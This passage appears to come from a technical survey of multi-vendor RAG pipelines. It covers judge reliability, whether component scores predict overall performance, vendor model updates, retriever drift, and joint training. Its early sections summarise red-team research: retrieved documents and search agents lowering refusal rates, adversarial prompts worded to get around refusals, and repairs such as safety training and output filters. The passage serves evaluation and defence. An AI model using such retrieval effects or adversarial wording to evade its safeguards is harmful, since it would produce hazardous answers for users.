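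Judges sometimes agree more closely. The five judges in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and images, reached 0.76 on a version of kappa for several judges. Agreement among three judges in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) fell below 0.6 on only one of five scenarios. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm.

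In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the pattern across the four conditions was generally the same whichever judge did the grading, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### Search agents and newer models

Many products now let the generator choose its own search queries and run several searches. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 systems, including some of these search agents, on 2,400 hazardous science questions. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the questions on its own, while o3 Deep Research, which searches the web, refused 45.0%. Google's Gemini Deep Research refused slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did alone, but the answers it gave were more harmful, averaging 3.01 on a scale that goes up to 5, compared with 2.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

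OpenAI and Google each built both systems in these comparisons, so separate ownership can't be the cause. But mixing companies makes the result harder to predict. In DeerFlow, an open-source research agent from ByteDance, the refusal rate of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 73.2% to 34.2%, while that of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B fell only from 64.9% to 52.5%. The Qwen version's answers also became less harmful, but it refused 88.3% of a separate set of harmless questions. These agents plan and search repeatedly, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the documents.

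Nawal and colleagues came closer to isolating it for commercial models. In their tests of six models, opposing pages raised every model's harm score, by 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. The strongest safety training may therefore hold up fairly well.

There is little evidence on current frontier models. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only without search. The experiments that changed little besides the documents used small open models and mostly older commercial ones, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to the generators that vendors sell now.

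### Training and testing with documents

Removing harmful documents doesn't help much when most harmful answers follow safe ones. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tried several repairs on a search agent built from Qwen 2.5 7B, which they had fine-tuned to answer ordinary questions well. They measured how often it gave harmful answers to 313 harmful requests:

| Repair | Harmful answers |
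|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| Remove unsafe documents | 35.2% |
| Block unsafe searches | 31.1% |
| Safety training that includes searching | 0.2% |

Zhan and colleagues' safety training rewarded safe searches as well as safe and helpful answers, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Its success fits the idea that ordinary safety training fails because it doesn't include documents. But both training and testing used BM25 and Wikipedia, so the results don't show whether the model would still refuse with a different retriever.

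An integrator that rents its generator usually can't retrain it this way, but it can add safety instructions to the prompt. These worked for some generators in Yu and colleagues' tests. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% alone, 57% with web search, and 73% with web search and safety instructions. The same instructions didn't help Mistral 7B, which refused 86% alone, 57% with search, and 55% with search and instructions.

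An integrator can also filter the finished answers. When Nawal and colleagues did this with a version of Llama Guard, only 5.1% of the answers that got through were harmful, but the filter also blocked 21% to 25% of harmless answers. A support assistant that blocked that many would be hard to use.

The integrator has to test any repair with documents in the prompt, because results from tests without them transfer poorly. An and colleagues also looked for adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Most of the prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B alone failed once it received documents. Prompts developed with documents worked better, but they lost some effect because their unusual wording changed which documents BM25 retrieved. A vendor's list of attacks on its generator can therefore omit attacks that work on the assembled pipeline.

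Separate ownership can make the right test hard to run. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the vendors' terms of service, and they didn't want to be banned. An integrator that rents its generator could face the same restriction. It would then need the vendor's permission to run the test or have to give the vendor a sample of its documents.

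## Do component test scores predict how the whole pipeline performs?

Integrators often have little besides each vendor's test scores to help them choose components, but those scores are poor predictors of how the finished pipeline performs. In a study of about 450 configurations, three improvements to retrieval produced well under half the gain that separate tests had predicted. How well a pipeline found documents was also almost unrelated to how faithful its answers were.

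### The LASAGNA study

LASAGNA is an open-source framework that Levy and colleagues built to test a component inside a complete pipeline. Each stage has a fixed interface, so replacing the reranker can't accidentally change what the embedder does. They varied eight stages:

| Stage | What varies | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | the embedder | 4 |
| Chunking | how the software cuts documents into chunks | 4 |
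| Enrichment | text added to the chunks beforehand, such as summaries | 4 |
| Search | the embedder alone or together with keyword search | 3 |
| Query augmentation | rewriting the question or splitting it into parts | 5 |
| Reranking | whether and how to reorder the results | 4 |
| Compression | whether to shorten the documents for the generator | 2 |
| Agentic gate | checks that can reject documents or a draft answer | 4 |

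These options allow 30,720 pipelines. Testing them all would have cost more than $600,000 in language-model fees, so Levy and colleagues used an algorithm to pick 242 that would still let them estimate the effect of each stage and each pair of stages. They ran 167 of these. They had dropped one enrichment method because it did not improve search in a small trial, and most of the pipelines they skipped used it. They added 138 configurations in 24 smaller experiments, many of which changed a single stage.

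The questions came from eight public benchmarks, and the documents went into one shared corpus of about 5,000, later expanded to 200,000. For each configuration, search was evaluated with NDCG@10 on 93 questions, and the answers were evaluated on 56 others. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote and graded the answers in all the main experiments.

Some of the pipelines combined components from different developers, with an embedder from BAAI, a reranker from Mixedbread and a generator from OpenAI. But Levy and colleagues didn't compare these pipelines with ones from a single company, so their findings are about combining components in general.

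### Three improvements that didn't add up

The baseline pipeline had an NDCG@10 of 0.412. Three changes, each tested separately, raised it the most:

| Change | Gain in NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Add a reranker | +0.084 |
| Add the opening of the source document as context | +0.062 |
| Turn off MMR | +0.046 |

MMR (maximal marginal relevance) is a rule that moves a document down the list if it resembles one already chosen. If the gains simply added up, the three changes together would give

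0.084 + 0.062 + 0.046 = 0.192, and 0.192 / 0.412 = 46.6%

The pipeline that combined them scored 0.483:

0.483 − 0.412 = 0.071, and 0.071 / 0.412 = 17.2%

It therefore delivered 37% of the predicted gain. Levy and colleagues made the same comparison for 17 combinations, and all fell short of the predicted gain by 7% to 72%, with a median shortfall of 41%.

The 17.2% is only an approximate measure of how much the three changes overlap, because the finished pipeline also differed from the baseline in other ways. Its published settings list a different reranker from the one that gained 0.084, and the listed one scored 0.026 lower in a direct comparison. The pipeline also had an agentic loop, which lowered NDCG@10 by 0.015 when tested alone. Both differences exaggerate the shortfall, but the pipeline also included two other techniques that had gained a combined 0.063 in separate tests, which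 should have reduced it.

### Why the gains overlap

Two components can correct the same mistakes. Suppose an embedder leaves the right chunk out of the top ten for 30 of 100 questions. A reranker alone would fix 12 of these, and better chunking alone would fix 10. If six of the questions they fix are the same, the two changes together fix 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 questions, not 22.

The results for MMR fit this explanation. Levy and colleagues turned MMR back on in four complete pipelines. NDCG@10 fell by 0.046 and 0.038 in the two without a reranker, and by 0.029 and 0.019 in the two with one. A reranker apparently offsets some of the loss from MMR, so turning MMR off helps less when the pipeline has a reranker.

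Among the pairs of stages, the embedder and the reranker had the strongest interaction for retrieval. Levy and colleagues suggest that a reranker has less to fix when the embedder already finds good candidates. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) report scores with the same pattern in *Beyond Relevance*. They tested 15 retrievers on requests for reports based on news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. Their main search score, α-nDCG, is a version of NDCG that gives less credit to documents that repeat facts from higher-ranked ones.

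| First search | No reranker | Qwen3-8B reranker | Rank1-7B reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.349 | 0.583 | 0.510 |
| PLAID-X | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3-8B embedder | 0.627 | 0.691 | 0.613 |

Rank1 raised the score by 0.161 when it reranked BM25's results and lowered it by 0.014 when it reranked the Qwen3 embedder's. If its developer had tested it only with BM25, the reported gain would have been accurate, but an integrator using the Qwen3 embedder could not have relied on it to predict the pipeline's performance.

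Adding a newer component can also make a pipeline perform worse than leaving it out. On Levy and colleagues' corpus, search without a reranker scored 0.454. A small reranker from 2019 raised that to 0.496, while three recent rerankers scored between 0.337 and 0.392 in a separate experiment. Levy and colleagues suspect that the recent models are better suited to web searches than to the study's mix of specialised questions.

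### Faithfulness gains came closer to adding up

For faithfulness, the reference score was 0.692. Four choices had positive effects: a larger embedder (+0.014), hierarchical chunking (+0.036), keyword search alongside the embedder (+0.018), and a gate called Speculative-RAG that drafts answers and then verifies them (+0.126). Together they predict

0.692 + 0.194 = 0.886, a gain of 28%

The best complete pipeline scored 0.911, a gain of 32%. But it didn't use exactly those four choices, so Levy and colleagues don't treat the match with the predicted gain as a controlled test. They also picked this pipeline because it had the highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The gate accounted for about two thirds of the predicted gain, which left little room for the gains from the other three choices to overlap with it.

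Before the experiments, Levy and colleagues had set a stricter test, under which they would count their hypothesis as confirmed if interactions between pairs of stages explained at least 20% of the variance in faithfulness. The test was not met. The planned analysis had 232 parameters, too many for the number of usable configurations. Substitute analyses gave 4% or 43%, depending on whether they averaged the answers first, and Levy and colleagues rely on neither figure.

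They then ran a smaller experiment on two stages, with all 20 combinations of query augmentation and agentic gate. The interaction between the stages was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but it explained only 3.3% of the variance left over after the two separate effects. Individual combinations could still score several points away from what adding those effects would predict. For example, splitting the question into parts scored 4.7 percentage points above the prediction with Speculative-RAG and 5.0 points below it with no gate.

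The retrieval result gives integrators good reason not to add up separately measured gains. The combined pipeline still beat the baseline, so the result doesn't show that combining components is harmful. The faithfulness result suggests that a large shortfall isn't inevitable, but the comparison is too loose to justify adding those gains either. The unmet test is evidence against the idea that interactions dominate faithfulness, but it didn't measure retrieval.

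### Does better retrieval mean better answers?

Across the 113 configurations with both scores, the correlation between retrieval quality (NDCG@10) and faithfulness was −0.01. Thirteen of them were strong on one measure and weak on the other. The embedder and enrichment mattered most for retrieval, while query augmentation and the gate mattered most for faithfulness.

However, the two scores came from different sets of questions. The correlation therefore shows that a retrieval score on one set didn't predict faithfulness on another. An integrator reading a vendor's benchmark is in the same position, because the benchmark's questions differ from the ones the integrator's pipeline will answer. The retrieved documents may still affect the answer to a given question.

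Samuel and colleagues found a much closer relationship when they based both scores on the same topics and the same list of facts that a complete report should contain. They checked how well the retrieved documents covered those facts and how many appeared in the report with a proper citation. The generator was always a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the correlation between the two scores across the 15 retrievers.

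| How the pipeline works | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One search, then the report | 0.81 |
| Three searches, then the report | 0.49 |
| Ten searches, then a summary of the extracted facts | 0.46 |
| Repeated searches to fill gaps | 0.29 |

With 15 retrievers, any correlation below about 0.5 could be due to chance. In the last pipeline, BM25 alone scored 0.349 for search and a combination of three retrievers with a reranker scored 0.653, yet the reports covered 49% of the facts in both cases. A generator that can search again can partly make up for a poor retriever by running different queries.

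This doesn't contradict the LASAGNA result, because Samuel and colleagues left out faithfulness, which they attribute to the generator. Retrieval scores can be a useful shortcut for estimating how complete the answers will be, as long as the test questions resemble the real ones and the pipeline searches only once.

### A larger corpus and a different generator

The best pipeline on a small corpus may not be the best on a large one. Levy and colleagues compared a pipeline they call Standard with one called Balanced, which keeps more chunks and arranges them by document section. They added documents that were irrelevant to the test questions and measured NDCG@10 again:

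| Documents | Standard | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.510 | 0.504 |
| 15,000 | 0.509 | 0.496 |
| 25,000 | 0.496 | 0.508 |
| 50,000 | 0.456 | 0.488 |
| 100,000 | 0.450 | 0.471 |
| 200,000 | 0.432 | 0.491 |

At 200,000 documents, Balanced led by 13.7%, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.003). Standard's early lead is less certain because it was tiny and came from single runs. The two pipelines may have performed equally well until the corpus grew. All the runs at a given size also used the same added documents, so a different set could give a different gap. Faithfulness did not steadily decline as the corpus grew, possibly because a larger corpus contains more documents that support the same claim.

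In another experiment, Levy and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the generator but kept each pipeline's retrieved documents, the answer prompt and the judge the same. Besides Standard and Balanced, they tested Speed, which has no reranker or gate, and Max-Reliable, which has the most processing.

| Pipeline | Faithfulness with GPT-5.1 | Faithfulness with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
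|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.565 | 0.749 |
| Standard | 0.758 | 0.833 |
| Balanced | 0.765 | 0.792 |
| Max-Reliable | 0.687 | 0.771 |

The new generator helped Speed, the lightest pipeline, most. Levy and colleagues conclude that a strong generator and an elaborate pipeline can partly substitute for each other. However, the gains didn't shrink steadily as pipelines became more elaborate, because Max-Reliable gained slightly more than Standard. Speed also had the most room to improve. The best-performing pipeline changed from Balanced to Standard, although the two had been almost tied under GPT-5.1.

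When each pipeline used its own prompt and wrote its own answers, Balanced scored 0.911 for faithfulness and Standard scored 0.739. When the experiment gave both the same prompt and generator, the gap shrank to 0.007. Balanced's advantage came mostly from how it wrote and checked its answers rather than from the documents it retrieved. The prompt an integrator writes can therefore matter more than a component whose test scores it compared.

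### Why a faithful answer can still be wrong

A faithfulness score doesn't fall when an answer relies on a document that is wrong, such as last year's configuration guide, or leaves something out. Suppose a customer asks whether an update is safe to install, and the retriever finds the announcement but not the page of known problems. The generator can get a perfect score for a one-sided answer that lists five benefits from the announcement. If it adds a correct warning learned in training, its score falls because the announcement doesn't support the warning.

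Balanced had much higher faithfulness than Standard, but it wasn't more accurate by exact match. Its answers were identical to the reference answer for 13.2% of the questions, compared with 16.3% for Standard. That gap amounts to only one or two of the 43 questions, and exact matching fails most answers written as full sentences.

Answer length also affects the faithfulness score. On another 50 questions, answers averaging 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 0.823, and answers averaging 249 tokens scored 0.644. A long answer makes more claims, so it has more chances to include an unsupported one. When Levy and colleagues adjusted for length, the long answers scored higher. An integrator could raise its score just by asking for one-sentence answers, but those answers would leave out more information.

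An evaluator needs a reference answer to find errors and omissions. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) compares automatic scores with people's ratings of the answers. Scores that used no reference answer tracked the ratings weakly. Scores from the tool RAGChecker matched the ratings most closely, especially recall, which measures how much of the reference answer's content the system's answer includes.

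### Four ways to test a pipeline

Evaluators can replace part of the pipeline with something they control, or run all of it. Each choice reveals different problems:

| Test | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect documents, real generator | Mistakes the generator makes with everything it needs | Retrieval failures, or how the generator copes with them |
| Real retriever, fixed generator | Which retriever leads to better answers from that generator | Whether another generator would give the same ranking |
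| Each document's effect on the answer | Retrieved documents that mislead or slant the answer | Missing documents, and some joint effects |
| Full end-to-end test | Failures from any combination of components, on the questions asked | The responsible component, or failures too rare to appear |

In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn human-written summaries of groups of news articles into requests, each with a list of sub-questions. They therefore knew which passages a complete answer needed. Given exactly those passages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 64.6% of the sub-questions on one collection and 61.8% on another. The human summaries covered about 95%.

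With the best real retriever, the same model covered 44.6% on the first collection. A perfect retriever would therefore have added 20 points there, and a writer as thorough as the human summarisers would have added another 31. Current generators would probably lose less than that. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiments with chosen documents tested safety in a similar way.

Only a test with the real retriever shows how the pipeline performs when the documents are imperfect. On the second collection, the embedder Contriever found passages that could answer 43.1% of the sub-questions, compared with 39.3% for BM25. But the answers written from Contriever's passages covered 36.6% of the sub-questions, compared with 38.2% for BM25's. An integrator that compared only the passages would have picked the retriever that led to slightly worse answers.

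To score a document by its effect, an evaluator can remove it and generate the answer again:

effect of a document = score with all k documents − score without that document

This takes k + 1 answers per question, and it can mislead when documents overlap. If two copies of last year's guide reach the generator, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they caused the wrong answer. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the generator one document at a time, but they could not detect effects that require two documents at once. Ju and colleagues used less compute by having a judge grade how well each passage answers each sub-question, which measures what the passage could contribute but not how the generator uses it.

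End-to-end tests include every interaction between components, but the result still depends on how evaluators score the answers. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes a team's entry to TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search systems. Two versions of the team's research agent differed only in their retrieval engine. One scored higher against a checklist of what a good answer should contain but won fewer head-to-head comparisons, and the team submitted both versions.

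End-to-end results may not transfer to another pipeline either. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four optional features with two models on 24 questions, and found that checking the answer after writing it mattered more than improving the search. But when the TREC team added a repair stage after the draft in another of its agents, performance fell.

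A small safety test can't rule out a low rate of harmful answers. If a pipeline gives no harmful answers to 56 test questions, its true rate on similar questions could still be about 5%, because a system with that rate would pass all 56 about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a failure. Singapore AISI recommends deciding in advance which failures would be unacceptable regardless of the average score, and fixing and retesting the system if any of them occurs.

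An integrator will probably need to use component scores to narrow the choice, then run the few remaining pipelines end to end on its own documents. It has to repeat the end-to-end test after replacing a component, because an upgrade that raises a retriever's own score can still make the pipeline's answers worse.

### How far to trust the numbers

Levy and colleagues used small question sets. The experiment on query augmentation and gates used 43 questions instead of the planned 200 because of rate limits on GPT-5.1. All the documents were in English and came from public benchmarks, so nobody knows whether a company's private files would produce the same shortfall. Both generators are about a year old, and a newer one may depend less on the pipeline around it.

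The faithfulness scores also depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1 had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35 on whether an answer was mostly faithful. Two people who graded 50 answers agreed more closely with GPT-5.1, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.77.

Large score differences between pipelines are more trustworthy than small ones. Levy and colleagues chose pairs of answers with similar faithfulness scores from 12 configurations and had two language models pick the more faithful answer in each pair. The models called 79% of the comparisons ties. The ranking from the remaining comparisons correlated at −0.36 with the original ranking, so an integrator shouldn't use these scores to choose between two pipelines that score similarly.

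None of these experiments measured harmful answers or political or gender bias. The 63% shortfall applies only to search quality on one corpus, so an integrator can't use it to estimate how much of a vendor's safety improvement will remain in a finished product.

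## What happens when a vendor updates its component?

An end-to-end test shows how the pipeline behaved at the time of the test, but vendors keep updating their models. A new version can be better on average and still fail on queries that the old one handled well. A new embedder usually requires a new search index, but a vendor can replace a reranker or generator without any visible sign of the change.

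### Why a new embedder needs a new index

The individual numbers in an embedder's vectors have no fixed meaning. Training only moves related texts closer together than unrelated ones, so two embedders can learn equally good arrangements that point in different directions. Take the toy example with two numbers per vector, and suppose a new embedder gives the whole arrangement a quarter turn clockwise:

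| Text | Old embedder | New embedder |
|---|---|---|
| Question about timeouts | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Configuration guide | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Billing page | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Each embedder works well alone. In both, the question has a dot product of 0.96 with the configuration guide and 0.6 with the billing page. But if the company uses the new embedder for questions and keeps its stored vectors from the old one, the results are

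new question × old configuration guide = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28

new question × old billing page = 0.8

and the billing page ranks first. Real embedders differ by more than a rotation, so turning the vectors back would not generally fix this. The company has to embed every chunk again.

Comparing vectors from two different embedding models may not cause an error. Google's gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 both return 3,072 numbers by default, so the dot product still gives a score, but the score is meaningless. Google's guide *Embeddings* calls the two models' vectors incompatible and tells customers who upgrade to embed all their data again.

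The Voyage 4 series is an exception. Its four models produce compatible vectors, according to Voyage AI's *Text Embeddings*, so an integrator can embed documents with the large model and queries with a cheaper one. MongoDB's *The Voyage 4 series now available* explains that earlier generations required the same model for both. Moving from Voyage 3 to Voyage 4 still requires a new index, according to the guide *Voyage 4* from Vercel, a company that passes requests on to AI vendors.

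Retiring an embedder can make the whole index useless. Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026) announced that requests to three older embedders would fail from 4 April. An integrator that relied on one of them still had its stored vectors but could no longer turn a new question into a vector comparable with them. That year, OpenAI mistakenly emailed customers that it would retire the embedder text-embedding-3-small. Before the correction, customers in the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* described the model as critical to their products.

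### Rerankers and generators can change unnoticed

Rerankers and generators don't use the stored vectors. A new version of either therefore works with the existing index, and its output usually has the same format, so the integrator's software keeps running.

Google uses the newest version of its reranker when an integrator doesn't name a model, because the default name, semantic-ranker-default@latest, always points to that version, according to Google Cloud's *Improve search and RAG quality with ranking API*. The default in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI products, has also been an "@latest" name, so an integrator can get these updates without choosing them. An update can change which pages are retrieved. Version 003 of the reranker reads up to 512 tokens of each document and version 004 reads up to 1,024, so after an update from 003 to 004, a page with its answer after the 512th token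 could rise in the ranking and push another page out of the top-k.

An integrator can prevent a vendor's update from changing its system by pinning, which means requesting one fixed version by name. From its 4.6 generation on, Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. Some of its older names pointed to the latest release of a model, and Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists similar names for Gemini generators.

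Pinning works only until the vendor retires the version. The table combines those pages with Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the deprecation policy of OpenAI.

| Models | How to request one version | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's generators | Any name from the 4.6 generation on | At least 60 days' notice |
| OpenAI's generators | A dated name, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | At least 6 months' notice for general models and 3 for specialised ones, but as little as 2 weeks for previews |
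| Google's generators | The version's own name, not an automatic one | Google announces a date after releasing the next stable version |
| Google's rerankers | A numbered name, such as semantic-ranker-default-004 | No dates set |
| Voyage's embedders | A numbered name, such as voyage-4 | Many older models still available |
| Cohere's embedders | A numbered name, such as embed-v4.0 | Version 2.0 stopped working in April 2026 |

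OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. A model's retirement date also depends on where an integrator rents it. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply on Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own, and Oracle's *Model Retirement Dates (Dedicated Mode)* gives separate dates for the Cohere models that Oracle hosts.

These periods are short compared with the time it takes to study a pipeline. Levy and colleagues tested their pipelines with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 61 days after announcing it, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. An integrator that chose a pipeline based on those results will soon be unable to rent either generator from its developer in the usual way.

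### Queries that a better retriever breaks

*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) measured how many queries an old retriever served but its replacement did not. The old retriever was BM25. The replacements were two embedders, BGE-large and E5-large, and SPLADE, a neural model that weights individual words. The paper tested all four on three public collections: Natural Questions (3,452 questions about Wikipedia), HotpotQA (7,405 questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages) and FiQA (648 questions about finance).

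A retriever serves a query if at least one passage that annotators marked as relevant is in its top-k. Each query therefore falls into one of four groups. For BGE on Natural Questions with k set to ten, the counts were:

| | BGE serves it | BGE fails |
|---|---|---|
| **BM25 served it** | 1,503 preserved | 97 broken |
| **BM25 failed** | 1,274 fixed | 578 still failing |

Replacing BM25 with BGE gained 1,274 queries and lost 97, or 6.1% of the 1,600 that BM25 had served. Any average would show a large improvement, because the net gain is 1,177 queries. All 45 combinations of retriever, collection and k had both a net gain and broken queries. The table gives the share of BM25's successes that were lost, as a range over the three replacements.

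| Collection | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28.6–37.5% | 3.9–6.1% | 1.6–2.3% |
| HotpotQA | 8.6–10.2% | 1.9–2.4% | 0.7–0.9% |
| FiQA | 18.0–23.0% | 9.2–12.4% | 2.4–5.8% |

With k set to one, the losses ranged from 8.6% to 37.5%. An integrator that passes only a few documents to its generator is most at risk from a new retriever. It also can't rely on a general ranking to find the safest replacement, because BGE broke more queries than E5 on Natural Questions but fewer on FiQA.

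The HotpotQA figures are probably too low for a pipeline that has to answer the questions, because an answer often requires more than one relevant passage. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to be in the top ten, the replacements lost 12.3% to 17.3% of BM25's successes. The figures could also be too high, because annotators haven't read every passage and a "broken" query may have a good new passage that nobody marked as relevant.

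Replacing keyword search with neural search is a much bigger change than a routine vendor update, so these percentages don't predict what a new release of the same embedder would do. When Irankhah and Arif made small changes to BM25's own settings, they broke only 20 to 23 of the 1,600 Natural Questions successes, compared with 63 to 97 for the neural replacements. The experiment doesn't show how many a typical vendor update would break.

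### How many answers got worse

To see whether broken queries lead to wrong answers, Irankhah and Arif gave the ten passages from each retriever to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. They used every HotpotQA query that a replacement had broken and an equal number that it had preserved. They counted an answer as worse if it was correct with BM25's passages but incorrect with the replacement's.

| Replacement | Broken queries | Worse answers, broken queries | Worse answers, preserved queries |
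|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 143 | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| E5 | 156 | 21.2% | 1.3% |
| SPLADE | 125 | 15.2% | 7.2% |

Most broken queries caused no new wrong answers because Qwen had already answered them incorrectly with BM25's passages. When Qwen had answered correctly with BM25, it nearly always answered incorrectly after the switch, in all 24 cases with BGE, 33 of 35 with E5 and 19 of 20 with SPLADE. These cases made up at most 0.51% of the HotpotQA queries that BM25 had served.

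A stronger generator could raise or lower that figure. It would probably answer more questions correctly with the old passages, so broken retrieval could spoil more answers, but it might also answer some questions correctly without any passage. The test covered one small generator, one collection and one value of k, so it shows that broken retrieval can spoil answers but not how often this happens in current products.

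### Keeping part of the old ranking

An integrator can reduce the number of broken queries by combining the old retriever with the new one. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) gives each document d a score based only on its position in the two lists:

RRF(d) = 1 / (60 + rank in the old list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the new list)

A document that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. Suppose one page ranks first in the new list and 30th in the old one, while another ranks fifth in both:

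1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275

1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0308

The second page ranks first because both retrievers place it fairly high. RRF never compares the retrievers' scores, so it can also merge lists from two embedders with incompatible vectors.

For BGE on Natural Questions, RRF cut broken queries from 97 to 23 while still passing on ten passages. But it also cut fixed queries from 1,274 to 896, so the net gain fell from 1,177 to 873. RRF saved 74 old successes and gave up 378 new ones, or about five for each one saved. That could be worthwhile if the old successes include questions about drug doses, but not if all the questions matter equally. For BGE on HotpotQA, RRF involved no such trade-off, cutting broken queries from 143 to 24 and raising the net gain from 604 to 677.

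Passing both top-ten lists to the generator in full would break no queries by this measure, but the generator could then receive up to 20 passages. Combining the lists in any way also requires the old retriever to keep running, which is easy with BM25, since anyone can run it, but impossible with a rented embedder after its vendor retires it. A reranker can also undo the benefit of combining the lists. Google Cloud's *Reranking search results with VertexRanker* describes a search product in which the reranker runs after RRF and replaces its order.

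### Measuring drift

An integrator also needs to know whether the assembled system behaves differently after an update. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic, the probability that two consecutive versions of a system give different outcomes for the same request:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising a payment. Suppose an integrator runs 1,000 test queries through the old and new versions of its system. The new version answers 15 queries that the old one declined, and declines 15 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is the same, but D is 30/1,000, or 3%, and the integrator has 30 cases to read.

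D doesn't count changes within a type of outcome. If the support assistant used to give the default timeout as 30 seconds and now gives 60, both outcomes count as "answer" and D doesn't change. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well. A high D can also be good. If the outcomes are "served" and "not served", replacing BM25 with BGE on Natural Questions gives a D of (1,274 + 97) / 3,452, or 40%, and most of those changes are improvements.

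Some differences are also due to chance, because a generator can respond differently to the same prompt. Integrators used to limit this variation with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic removed it from its interface in October 2026. Running the old version twice gives a baseline. If the outcomes of those two runs differ 2% of the time, a D of 3% after an update is only weak evidence that the update changed the system's behavior.

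### Testing an update at three levels

Xu, Weytjens and colleagues (2025), in *RAGOps*, propose testing each change to a pipeline at three levels. They use "component" more broadly than usual, for the whole retriever, and call the embedder a module. For a new embedder, the tests would be:

| Level | What to test | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Module | The embedder alone | Whether similar texts still get similar vectors |
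| Component | The retriever | NDCG on benchmark questions and real queries |
| System | The full pipeline | Faithfulness and correctness of the answers |

Xu and colleagues also recommend trying the new version on live queries. In shadow testing, the new version runs alongside the old one, but users see only the old version's answers. The integrator can then release the new version to a small share of users and expand gradually. Xu and colleagues base this design on software practice rather than an experiment, so they don't estimate how many failures it would catch.

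The test questions need updating too, because customers start asking about new products. Xu and colleagues suggest adding questions when, for instance, fewer than 85% of live queries closely resemble something in the test set. Old questions should stay in the set, since only they can reveal that a query that used to work now fails.

Vendors update and retire judge models as they do other models. Levy and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 as their judge, so after April an integrator continuing that work would need a new one. A change in the average score could then come from the judge instead of the pipeline. To tell which, the integrator can save the old answers and have the new judge grade them too.

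### An evaluation covers one combination of versions

A system evaluation covers only the versions of the embedder, reranker, generator and corpus that were in place during the test. If each of the three models has an old and a new version, there are eight possible pipelines, and several can be live at once during a gradual release. An evaluation report therefore has to list the exact version of every component, which an integrator that requests an "@latest" model may not know.

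A system's alignment can change even if every vendor improves its own model. A better embedder may also be better at finding dangerous passages, and a bias correction tuned to one generator may skew the answers of the generator that replaces it. A vendor that tests only its own component would have no reason to notice either problem.

A company that built every component would face the same broken queries and have to rebuild the same index. An integrator that uses other vendors' components also doesn't control when they change. It can pin Claude Haiku 5.5 until at least 7 October 2027 under Anthropic's current schedule, but its reranker could still change next week. For a component it can't pin, the integrator has to repeat the system test on a schedule, because the vendor may not announce changes. Each time, it should also individually check the answers that must never be wrong, such as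 the dose for a four-year-old.

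## Can the components be trained to work together when no one owns them all?

In small experiments, training all of a system's models together on the quality of its final output has worked better than training them separately. But joint training requires access to every model's weights, which an integrator that rents its models doesn't have. The integrator can still train the components it controls on the answers that a closed generator produces. Nearly all the evidence is about the accuracy of answers rather than their safety.

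### One rating for several models

Suppose a customer gives the support assistant a thumbs-down for saying that the default timeout is 60 seconds. The rating doesn't show whether the embedder or the reranker should have ranked this year's guide higher, or whether the generator should have detected that the guide it received was a year old. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Training can tolerate some misassigned credit, but the credit has to be right on average over many ratings.

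A compound system can fail even when no component has made a mistake. In *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and the image generator DALL·E for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier. In one run, GPT-4 wrote captions for a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat. DALL·E drew each one accurately, but the pictures didn't show a clear progression. Another run, with captions from "slightly annoyed" to "furious", worked better. People can say which set of pictures they prefer, but they can't compare the captions without knowing how DALL·E will draw them. OpenAI built both models, so this problem can arise even when one company owns every component.

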